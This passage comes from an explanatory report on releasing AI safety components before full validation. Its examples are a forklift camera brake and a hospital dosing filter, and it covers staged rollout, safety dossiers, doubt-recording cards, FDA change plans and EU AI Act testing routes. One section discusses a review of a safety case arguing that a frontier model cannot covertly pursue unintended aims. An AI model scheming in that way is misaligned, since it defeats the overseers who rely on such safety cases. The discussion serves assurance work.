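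That result depends on the tenfold reduction. If the evidence supports only a halving of collisions, the benefit falls to £2,000 and the ratio rises to 2.5, which is more open to argument. If there is no evidence of any reduction, the employer has no benefit to weigh against the cost. The duty can favour introducing a tool before full validation, but only if there is already some evidence of benefit.

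The duty also covers the harm a safety measure may cause. HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, which protect the public from falling objects but put the scaffolders who install them at risk of falling. The employer must also control the risk to the scaffolders, and should not install the fans if that risk remains greater than the risk to the public. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* adds that a measure against one hazard should not compromise the controls on others. These rules closely match premises 2 and 3.

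Under HSE's approach, showing that a safety tool is better than none is not enough, because employers have to compare the available options. They must choose the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. The warehouse could install better lamps or a barrier, both of which are easier to evaluate than a vision model. Even if an unvalidated camera is better than nothing, it may be a poor reason to delay the barrier.

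HSE says it makes most of its judgements by comparing an employer's practice with established good practice, which is unlikely to exist for a new kind of AI tool. Without it, the employer would have to compare the risks and costs explicitly. New technology can also make a higher standard reasonably practicable, so an employer that was right to reject the camera this year may have to reconsider once better evidence appears. The duty does not exempt the vendor from product-safety law.

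### What can be checked before release

The vendor can check most of premise 2 in advance. Engineers can measure the hardest stop the camera can command, find out which loads that stop would throw, and use shadow mode to count how often the camera would have braked unnecessarily. They are less likely to find rare interactions with other equipment or the effects of a future update.

Shadow mode can test only part of premise 1. It can show how many people the camera detects, including those the driver failed to notice, but not whether injuries fall, because that also depends on how people behave once the brake is live. A hospital faces the same limit with the dosing filter, since an accurate warning helps only if the clinician acts on it.

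For premise 4, the warehouse can test whether drivers understand the camera's stated limits before they first use it, but only use will show whether they still act on those limits six months later. For premise 5, the warehouse can estimate the harm from waiting in advance but can't measure it, and the estimate is no more reliable than the evidence for premises 1 to 3.

Premise 3 depends most on experience in use. A simulator can show whether a driver trusts a wrong signal on the first day, but habits form and skills fade over months. The warehouse could record how often drivers brake before the camera does, and compare that with their record from before the camera was connected. If drivers start braking later or less often, the safety case's assumption that they fail at only one crossing in ten is no longer justified.

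## What a minimal early release would have to contain

A minimal early release is a first version with a deliberately narrow function, narrow claims and incomplete validation. Vendors need one because some evidence, such as whether drivers keep looking for themselves, comes only from use. The release has to produce this evidence at little risk to the people nearby. No standard defines a minimal early release, so vendors have to work out what it should contain from what standards require of finished safety components.

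### What can be small and what cannot

The vendor can cut functions, sites, users and claims. For example, the camera might brake for people ahead of the truck but not behind it, in four aisles of one warehouse, for a few trained drivers. Each cut leaves fewer situations to test.

The hazard analysis has to be complete for everything that remains in the release. A narrower release needs a shorter analysis, but without one nobody knows which cuts make the release safer. The vendor also has to show that the camera does not interfere with the driver's brake or the other existing safeguards, because those protect people when the camera fails.

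The first release also needs traceability, which means a record that links each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to a test, and each test to the exact version tested. Without it, nobody at the warehouse could tell after an accident whether the model on the truck was the version that passed the tests.

Finally, the warehouse must be able to withdraw the camera quickly and be no worse off than before it was installed. This is hard because users come to depend on a tool, as hospitals did on the original Epic sepsis model. The warehouse therefore has to maintain the old safeguards and the drivers' existing habits for as long as the camera is in use.

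In the software industry, a "minimum viable product" is instead the least a company can give customers to find out whether the product is worth developing. Its faults are tolerable because customers can complain or stop using it, but a worker who steps out from behind a pallet can't avoid the harm from a faulty safety component in either of those ways.

Developers can still build safety software in small steps, using agile methods with short development cycles. *Assumptions Underlying Agile Software Development Processes* (2014) warned that these methods rest on assumptions about documentation, quality assurance and redesign that may not hold for safety-critical work. But it concluded that teams could combine agile methods with formal techniques, and that early working code helps when requirements are still unclear. *Scrum for cyber-physical systems* (2017) suggested adding test coverage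 and links from requirements to code to the "definition of done", the conditions work must meet before a team counts a cycle as finished.

*From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (2025) points out that aviation's DO-178C standard does not prescribe a development model. The paper proposes tools that produce the certification documents at every iteration and reuse those from earlier ones. These proposals concern how a team builds software and don't justify putting each iteration into service.

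Software can also enforce traceability. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that stores each test result with its conditions and a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact model file. The prototype blocks a release if a required result is missing or too low. This would stop the vendor from shipping an untested model by mistake, but it checks only the properties someone thought to list.

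### The dossier

The table lists what the vendor and the warehouse should write down before first use. "Standard" means that an existing standard requires the item, at least for the systems that standard covers. "Guidance" means that a published method recommends it. "Inference" means that the item is only inferred from the earlier evidence.

| Item | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and exclusions | Task, place, users and conditions, and the uses ruled out | Standard: safety manual for existing software (IEC 61508) |
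| 2. Hazards | Harm from misses, false alarms, delay and loss of function | Standard: hazard analysis (IEC 61508). Inference: these four headings as a minimum |
| 3. Exact claim | How much risk reduction, for which hazard, in which conditions | Standard: stated function and reliability (IEC 61508). Inference: a tenfold cap, by analogy with IEC 61511 |
| 4. Data and tests | Origin of the data, results for each group, and known gaps | Guidance: TR 5469 and AMLAS. Inference: starting use despite the gaps |
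| 5. Existing safeguards | Tests showing that older protections work as before | Standard: independence of protective layers (IEC 61511). Inference: measuring users' habits |
| 6. Fallback | What happens when the component is wrong, late or switched off | Guidance: AMLAS |
| 7. User information | Limits, in words that users can act on | Standard: safety manual (IEC 61508). Inference: telling bystanders too |
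| 8. Incident log | Each miss and false alarm, with its type, version and conditions | Guidance: fault records for proven-in-use claims. Inference: logging misses that hurt nobody |
| 9. Responsibility | Who may start, change and stop the release | Standard: assigned responsibility for functional safety (IEC 61508). Inference: one named person who can stop it alone |
| 10. Change control | Permitted changes and the tests each must pass | Standard: control of changes (IEC 61511, IEC 62304) |
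| 11. Stop conditions | Events and numbers that pause or end the release | Inference |

The standards expect validation before use, so the stop conditions are inferred rather than taken from them. A release that starts with gaps in its validation needs limits agreed in advance. Otherwise the people who want it to continue will decide whether each new failure matters.

### The forklift's dossier

Suppose the warehouse has six trucks and has installed both the better lamps and the barrier that halves the number of crossings. The numbers below are invented, but they follow from the earlier examples.

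1. Purpose and exclusions: The camera brakes a truck moving forwards at up to two metres a second when a person is ahead, in aisles 1 to 4. It does not cover reversing, dim light, other aisles or driving with raised forks.
2. Hazards: After a miss, the truck may hit someone the driver has not seen. A false alarm may shed the load onto a bystander. A signal that comes more than 1.5 seconds after a person appears is too late. Loss of function is dangerous if drivers have come to rely on the camera.
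3. Claim: In these conditions, the camera prevents nine in ten of the collisions that would otherwise happen. The vendor claims no safety integrity level.
4. Data and tests: The camera has passed 29 staged crossings without a miss for each of eight groups, such as kneeling workers and people partly hidden by pallets. That supports a miss rate of at most 10% in each group.
5. Existing safeguards: The brake pedal works normally with the camera on, off and crashed. The warehouse has recorded how early drivers brake without the camera.
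6. Fallback: If the lens is dirty, the light is low or the latest image is more than 0.2 seconds old, ordinary code slows the truck gently to walking pace and turns on a warning lamp.
7. User information: Drivers get a one-page list of the people and conditions the camera handles badly. Signs warn pedestrians that trucks may not stop for them.
8. Incident log: The truck stores images, speed, model version and who braked first at every crossing. A reviewer labels each miss and each unnecessary stop.
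9. Responsibility: The warehouse's safety manager can switch off the camera brake on all six trucks without asking the vendor.
10. Change control: The model stays frozen, and the vendor cannot update it remotely.
11. Stop conditions: The warehouse switches the brake off after any injury, any load shed by the camera's braking, or a second miss within a block of 30 crossings. It also does so if drivers start braking later than before.

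Testing each group separately avoids relying on an average. If the miss rate is at most 10% in every group, it is also at most 10% in any mixture of them, including the people the driver fails to react to. This works only if the groups cover the conditions that matter and if, within each group, the camera misses people equally often whether or not the driver reacts.

The second-miss rule would stop a camera with a 2% miss rate in about 12% of blocks, a camera with a 10% miss rate in 82%, and one with a 20% miss rate in 99%. A stricter rule would catch bad cameras sooner but also withdraw more good ones.

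Load shedding needs a different kind of evidence. At 50 false stops a year, the earlier allowance of 0.04 thrown loads a year permits at most one thrown load per 1,250 stops. Showing that by counting would take more than 3,700 test stops without a thrown load.

Engineers can do better by measuring the braking. Stopping from two metres a second within three metres takes an average deceleration of:

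2² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 0.67 metres per second squared

If only friction holds the load on the forks, with a coefficient of 0.2, the load starts to slide at a deceleration of 0.2 × 9.8, or about 2 metres per second squared, which is three times that average. A smooth stop should be safe, but a brake that grabs at first may not be, and a tall or loosely stacked load may topple at a lower deceleration.

The vendor could fit a limiter that keeps peak deceleration below 1 metre per second squared and test it with the least stable load the warehouse permits. A simple switch could disable automatic braking and hold the truck to walking pace while the forks are raised. Engineers can validate the limiter and the switch by ordinary methods, so this part of the dossier can be complete.

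### Five stages

The release can then give the component more influence step by step. The sequence and the pass marks here are inference.

| Stage | Entry test | Exit test |
|---|---|---|
| Offline testing | Hazard analysis complete, model frozen, pass marks written down | 29 clean crossings in each group; limiter and fallback pass their own tests |
| Shadow mode | The camera has no connection to the brake | No miss in 30 real crossings; at most one false stop per truck per 80 hours |
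| Advice to a person | Drivers can explain the camera's limits; a practice withdrawal has worked | Drivers brake as early as before and still respond to the buzzer |
| Limited automatic action | An outside assessor has accepted the dossier; two trucks, day shift only | 30 crossings without meeting a stop condition |
| Wider use | The safety case includes the record so far; each new site has compared its conditions with the old ones | Full validation, or withdrawal on a date fixed in advance |

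With the barrier in place, six trucks meet about 150 people a year, so shadow mode would last about ten weeks. Two trucks would need about seven months to complete the fourth stage. A vendor with customers elsewhere could go faster by pooling data from comparable sites. If a truck triggers a stop condition, the camera goes back to shadow mode until somebody has found the cause.

Each stage needs its own claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent, set at a company called RobotCorp where managers have to decide whether to fund more work. Its claim is only that someone could later show the agent is safe to deploy, once RobotCorp has put the specified controls in place and the evidence has met its objectives. The forklift's shadow-mode dossier could be similarly modest, since it only has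 to show that recording is harmless and likely to settle the open questions.

The advice stage is not always safer than the automatic braking stage that follows it, because drivers may learn to wait for a buzzer more readily than for a brake that acts only after they have failed to brake. If drivers start braking later during the advice stage, the warehouse should not simply move on to automatic braking. It might return to shadow mode until drivers brake as early as they did before, then run a short trial of automatic braking without the buzzer.

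### Approving updates in advance

A staged release produces a tested version, which the vendor will soon want to replace. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, so that a product meant to protect those systems harmed them. But requiring a new approval for every update would discourage vendors from fixing known faults.

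For medical devices, FDA offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

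- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and send out the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

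FDA's August 2025 reissue of the guidance keeps these three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, notes that the reissue also explains when a change still needs a new application.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original's. The manufacturer can release an update that meets both conditions. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contains no tests for it.

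If an update fails its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it has to record the result and not implement the update. FDA allows a repeat test if an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan. That is reasonable when a test computer has broken down, but a manufacturer could abuse it by explaining away failures and retesting until the update passes. An assessor should therefore ask to see every failed run. Departing from the plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows FDA to seek its seizure.

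The FDA also expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points even though each passed the comparison with the version before it.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, followed these rules. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers made sure that no patient's data was in both the training and test sets, and compared subgroup results with those of the previous version. Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug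 Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024.

The camera vendor could copy the method even though FDA does not regulate forklifts. Its plan might permit retraining on more images from the same type of camera, but not extending the system to reversing or to new types of truck. Each new version would have to pass tests on the stored crossings and on newly staged ones, as well as a short period in shadow mode. The warehouse would keep the old version ready to reinstall.

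The first version must still be well tested, even if it comes with a plan for later changes. The FDA authorises such a plan only together with a device, and only after finding enough evidence for both the device and each planned change. The plan solves the problem of updates but does not fill gaps in the original evidence.

### Where the hospital filter differs

A first release of the dosing filter could be equally narrow, highlighting suspicious doses of 20 common medicines for a pharmacist on one adult ward. Three of its features make the dossier harder to fill in.

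The first is open-ended input. The warehouse can keep trucks out of dim aisles, but the hospital cannot stop clinicians from asking about a 21st medicine or phrasing a question oddly. The filter therefore needs to show a "not checked" message for everything outside its scope, because clinicians could mistake the lack of a warning for approval. The ward's previous dosing reference must stay available as the fallback.

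The supplier may also change the model, so the system's owner cannot assume that the approved version will stay the same (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). A change control plan does not solve this, because the owner can't describe in advance a change it doesn't know about.

If the model's weights are downloadable, the vendor could keep the version fixed by running its own copy. If the model is an online service, the vendor could check that the supplier keeps to the agreed version by running a few hundred known dangerous drafts through the filter every morning, and switch the filter off if the results change. Pharmacists would have to keep adding new drafts, since a changed model might still give the same results on the old ones.

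The hardest difference to deal with is that harm is difficult to observe. In the earlier example, the assistant writes 100,000 drafts a year, 100 of them dangerous. A month in shadow mode would contain about eight dangerous drafts, and the filter could catch all eight and still have a miss rate of 31%. If the filter misses one dangerous draft a year, a pharmacist who checks 1,000 of that year's drafts at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. And when a patient gets worse after receiving the wrong dose, the illness may seem to be the cause.

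The hospital therefore can't rely on incident reports to trigger its stop conditions. It needs to plant test drafts, which never reach a clinician, and routinely compare prescriptions with the advice that preceded them. Even then, two pharmacists may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe how evaluators without an agreed right answer often compare an AI system with existing practice, which may not have been formally certified either. To judge the filter this way, the hospital would measure how many dangerous drafts the ward's pharmacists catch without it.

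American and British regulators were still developing their approaches to such products in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. In August, FDA (2026) had asked for views on how to assess generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards. Its proposal considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A filter that only highlights doses for a pharmacist would rank low on independence but high on potential harm.

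### Recording a doubt

The safety case for an early release should show which questions are still open. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers search systematically for "defeaters", reasons why a claim in the safety case might be false. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that developers then have to resolve each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

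*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of doubt, and the forklift could have all of them:

- The logic may have a hole, for example if the case covers misses and false alarms but forgets delay.
- The evidence may be thin, as when only ten tests support a claim.
- The reasoning may be valid but rest on something untrue in this warehouse, such as the assumption that the driver and the camera fail independently.
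- Outside conditions may change, for instance if a customer switches to reflective pallet wrap. Monitoring during use helps most with this kind.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and then designed a standard form for recording such doubts. The form covers what is in doubt, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it arises, and how the developers are dealing with it. It also gives each doubt a status, such as "open" or "mitigated".

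The worked example concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. In glare or partial cloud, the sensors can disagree, and the drone then switches back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed fix stops the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun. According to the card, some aircraft cannot use this fix and a risk of missed aircraft remains, so its status is still "open".

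A reviewer can find problems in the card that its writers did not point out. The card lists radar clutter as one cause, but keeping a camera away from the sun does not reduce radar clutter. It also treats delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, although a 1.6-second delay would be within that limit. Both problems would be hard to spot if the team had written only that it had "addressed sensor disagreement" in the safety case.

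A simplified card for the forklift might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | The camera misses at most one person in ten |
| Doubt | It may miss someone who is both kneeling and partly hidden, a combination the eight groups did not test |
| Evidence so far | Ten staged crossings without a miss, so the miss rate could still be 26% |
| When it matters | When people pick goods from floor level while trucks are running |
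| Protection for now | No floor-level picking in aisles 1 to 4 during truck hours |
| Remaining risk | Someone kneels to pick up a dropped item |
| Owner and deadline | Safety manager; 19 more crossings before automatic braking starts |
| Status | Open |

Cards can also mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones. They also found published doubts that amounted to "unless it doesn't work", which contain nothing to test. They have applied the cards to two case studies but have not yet studied how other teams use them.

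### What an assessor should reject

One defence against a selective list is for assessors to write their own list of doubts before they read the developer's. Barrett and colleagues recommend this after reviewing a published safety case from Google DeepMind, which argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They praised the case for its unusually clear structure, but found gaps that would also be grounds for rejecting a dossier for a forklift or a hospital filter:

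- The dossier does not identify the decision it supports. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to approve the model or had written it as research.
- The claim is vague. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", and "improves warehouse safety" would be no better.
- The system has no clear boundary. An assessor needs to know whether the claim covers only the model or also its tools and guards. For the forklift, that means the limiter and the fallback.
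- The setting is open-ended. "Internal deployment" could have meant one team at Google or some 185,000 employees.
- Nothing would end the claim. The reviewers wanted a safety case to include how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.
- A doubt remains open, but nobody has assessed the risk or explained why it is acceptable.
- The evidence for a critical function consists only of tests from the outside, or covers the product but not the organisation that runs it.

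The last two need some judgement, because an early release has open doubts by definition. The forklift card would be acceptable for shadow mode, where a miss changes nothing, but not for automatic braking if the warehouse still allowed floor-level picking. Tests from the outside can support a tenfold claim for a camera backed up by a driver and a barrier, but not a claim that the camera can replace them.

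Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the DeepMind case, far more than the few days Lundteigen describes for a conventional assessment. Barrett and colleagues note that if they had worked more closely with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information first. An assessor can check in an afternoon whether a dossier states the decision, the claim, the boundary and the setting. The assessor should return a dossier that lacks any of these rather than spend weeks on its test results.

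## European Union rules on use before full conformity

A vendor whose dossier satisfies an assessor may still have no right to sell the product. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking before the system goes on the market or into service. The Act has no category for an early release, but it offers three ways to test a system before it conforms and one way to sell a system before the assessment is finished. The camera brake and the dosing filter can each use only some of these four routes.

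### A beta version is still a product

Calling a release a "beta" or a "pilot" does not change how the AI Act treats it. Under the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company makes a system available when it supplies it as part of its business, even if the customer pays nothing. This includes a free trial for one customer. The Act also covers a tool that a company builds for itself, because putting a system into service includes the provider's own use. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, so a vendor cannot wait until it has customers to consider whether its system is high-risk.

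The Act exempts research and development, but under Article 2(8) the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The filter's vendor can run invented questions through it on the vendor's own computers without the Act applying. Once the filter checks live answers on a ward, the vendor is testing in real-world conditions. Running the filter in shadow mode there probably counts too, since the definition depends on where and why the test takes place and has no exception for outputs that affect nothing.

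### Start dates and the law until then

The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. European Union legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the supporting standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. So far they have produced one harmonised standard, on quality management.

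Until those dates, product law governs what a vendor may sell. A dosing filter that is a medical device already needs an assessment under the Medical Devices Regulation. A forklift or a separately sold camera brake must meet the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to address the product's hazards, including those its software creates, before the first sale. The postponement affects only the AI-specific duties, such as those on training data and logging.

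Products sold before the start dates can avoid those duties for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amending regulation applies this rule to the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit may keep selling identical units without further certification. A vendor could sell one copy of the filter in July 2028 and go on selling that version for years. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

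This rule gives vendors an incentive to leave a model unchanged, which is bad when the model is a safety component. Retraining the filter to catch doses it is known to miss could count as a significant change and trigger all the duties, while continuing to sell the flawed version would not.

### Who carries out the assessment

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, which include aircraft and now machinery, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the product law itself has to incorporate the AI requirements.

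| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in Section A products | Whoever the product law requires, checking the AI Act's requirements as well |
| AI in Section B products | Whoever the product law requires |

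Some Section A manufacturers may assess their own conformity if they apply standards or common specifications for all the Act's technical requirements, but none could do so today. The one published standard is for quality management, a separate duty, so it does not appear to cover those requirements. If the other standards are still missing in August 2028 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, these manufacturers will need a notified body to do the assessment.

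A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider foresaw and planned in the first assessment do not count. This exclusion is a looser counterpart to the FDA's predetermined change control plan. Article 43(4) makes the exclusion explicit for systems that keep learning after release, and the general definition seems to exclude planned retraining of a frozen model too. A vendor that expects to retrain should therefore include the planned changes and their tests in the first assessment.

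### Four routes before full conformity

| Route | Open to | Who authorises it | Time limit | May the vendor sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (Article 57) | Innovative AI systems; high-risk Section B products only once their own law contains the AI requirements | The national authority, by agreeing a plan | Set in the plan | No |
| Real-world testing (Article 60) | Annex III uses and Section A products | The market surveillance authority | Six months, plus six | No |
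| National test framework (Article 60a) | Section B products, in countries that adopt a framework | The authority named in the framework | Six months, plus six | No |
| Derogation (Article 46) | In practice, Annex III uses | The market surveillance authority | A limited period while the assessment continues | Yes, in that country |

On all three testing routes, the provider remains liable for any damage it causes. Article 46 has no liability rule, so ordinary liability law applies there as well.

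### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a pilot project that simulates a sandbox.

The company and the authority first agree a plan that covers the aims, conditions, methods and timetable. If the work involves testing on real users, the plan must include a real-world testing plan. Article 57 has no consent rule of its own, so the plan for such tests should say whose consent the company needs. The authority can halt the work, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk that nobody can mitigate.

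The main legal benefit is protection from fines. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not fine a company for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the system and gave guidance. The filter's vendor would therefore want the medical-device authority involved from the start.

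At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. Notified bodies must take the report "positively into account", which may speed up the assessment. However, the report is not a certificate and does not by itself allow the company to sell the product.

Article 59 also lets companies in a sandbox reuse certain personal data collected for another purpose. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. The provision would suit a filter vendor testing on stored patient records, but would not cover using those records to block a live answer about the same patients.

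The usefulness of the sandboxes will depend on their staffing. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) cites a World Bank warning, from a study of financial technology, that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Small companies get priority access, and they probably have the most to gain from free advice on what an assessor will expect.

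### Real-world testing under Article 60

Article 60 lets a provider test a system on real users without joining a sandbox. It covered only Annex III uses until the 2026 amendments extended it to Section A products. The provider sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned and registers the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this. To test for longer than six months, the provider only has to notify the authority in advance and explain why.

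Participants must give informed consent before the test and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The Act defines a "subject" as someone who participates in the test, so it is unclear whether patients count when only clinicians use the filter. A cautious hospital would ask both patients and clinicians for consent.

Users must also be able to effectively reverse or disregard the system's output. A filter that highlights a suspicious dose easily meets this condition, but one that blocks the answer needs an override fast enough for an emergency.

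The provider must report any serious incident and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly, and the authority can inspect the test without warning.

A test that meets all these conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A provider that breaks one of them, for instance by running the test past twelve months, loses that protection and may have an unassessed product in use. The protection applies only under the AI Act. Article 60 does not change the testing rules in product law, so a filter that is a medical device must meet those as well.

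### National test frameworks under Article 60a

Machinery falls outside Article 60 because it is now in Section B. The new Article 60a allows, but does not require, member states to permit similar tests. A country that does must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The provider and the authority must then agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval.

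A framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, such as consent, the time limit, incident reports and liability. It does not have to require that users can reverse the system's output, because Article 60a leaves that condition out. This makes it easier for the camera brake to qualify, since nobody can reverse an emergency stop that has already thrown a load. But it also removes a protection for people near the truck, so the authority should ask for a substitute, such as a limiter on deceleration.

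Consent is harder to arrange in a warehouse than on a ward. The drivers clearly take part in the test. The workers who walk in front of the trucks arguably do too, because the test checks whether the brake stops the truck for them. Employees may find it difficult to refuse their employer, and a visiting lorry driver who wanders into the aisle has not consented. The warehouse could deal with visitors by allowing only people who have consented into the test aisles, but making sure that employees can refuse freely is harder.

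The time limit is tight for a staged release. In the earlier plan, shadow mode takes about ten weeks and the trial of automatic braking about seven months. That leaves less than three months for the stage in between, when the camera only advises the driver.

The drafting also leaves a gap, because the definition that keeps a test from counting as a market release mentions Articles 57 and 60 but not 60a. Article 60a requires tests to comply with the product law, but adds that this requirement must not prevent the testing the article is meant to allow. On a sensible reading, a camera under test does not yet need the conformity marking that the test is supposed to help it obtain. The vendor should still ask the authority to confirm this in the agreed plan.

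### The derogation for exceptional reasons

Article 46 is the only one of the four routes that permits a sale. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, a market surveillance authority can let a provider put a high-risk system on the market in the authority's country before the assessment is complete. The article seems to be meant for cases such as the contamination of a city's drinking water, when a company has an AI system, still under assessment, that can detect the contamination and shut the right valves.

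Under the third paragraph of the derogation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, the authority may grant a vendor's request only if it concludes that the system already complies with the Act's technical requirements. The vendor can release the system before the conformity assessment is finished, but still needs evidence that it complies. The derogation is therefore of little use for a component whose validation is incomplete, even if the vendor believes that people will die because of the delay. After an authorisation, other member states have 15 days to object, and if one does, the Commission decides whether the authorisation stands.

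Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before requesting authorisation if there is an imminent threat to life. If the market surveillance authority then refuses authorisation, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

Neither of the two examples can use Article 46. Its last paragraph limits Section A products to the derogations in their own product law, and the article does not apply to Section B products at all. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) added a separate emergency procedure to the Machinery Regulation, but it is for emergencies affecting the EU's internal market, so a vendor that only wants to release a product sooner would not qualify.

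### Machinery after the move

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive in January and will then govern how a manufacturer brings an AI brake to market. If a product on the regulation's Annex I list needs a notified body, that body can examine a sample, check each unit or approve the manufacturer's quality system. Manufacturers of machines not on the list assess conformity themselves.

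The regulation does not yet contain the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must add them through a delegated act, which lets it amend technical parts of a law, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The Commission will presumably also have to decide whether brakes already on sale get the same grace period as other AI systems.

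In the meantime, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards under the AI Act may presume that its product meets the machinery rules on high-risk AI. However, those machinery rules do not exist yet, and neither do most of the standards.

Ståhl and Romani object that the move leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create a protection that the law does not provide. They also consider the move unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, is less concerned and stresses that the essential health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in full. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* likewise describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped.

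The calmer view is right about the period up to August 2028, because the AI Act's own requirements would not have applied to any regulated product before then. Medical devices face the same wait as forklifts. The machinery rules also partly address AI by requiring control systems with self-evolving behaviour to allow safety-related decisions to be recorded. This would help with the union paper's example of a brake that fails without leaving a trace. Whether the requirement covers a frozen model depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving".

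The objection is stronger for the period afterwards. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements will automatically start to apply to medical devices, but none will apply to machinery. Some of the Act's protections are also not among those due to be transferred. Under Article 26, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, put trained people in charge of overseeing it, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. That article does not apply to machinery, and the delegated act only has to reproduce manufacturers' duties. The warehouse's workers will therefore not have these rights under the AI Act, though general workplace law may require something similar.

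### What component suppliers owe

Many vendors of safety components depend on evidence that only their suppliers hold. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For the filter, that could include notice before the language model changes, a record of known failures, and access for testing. It would not necessarily include the training data, because the Act also protects trade secrets.

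The original provider has a second duty under Article 25(2). If a customer, such as the hospital, becomes the provider by turning an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate with it. The amendments specify that this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. They also make breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

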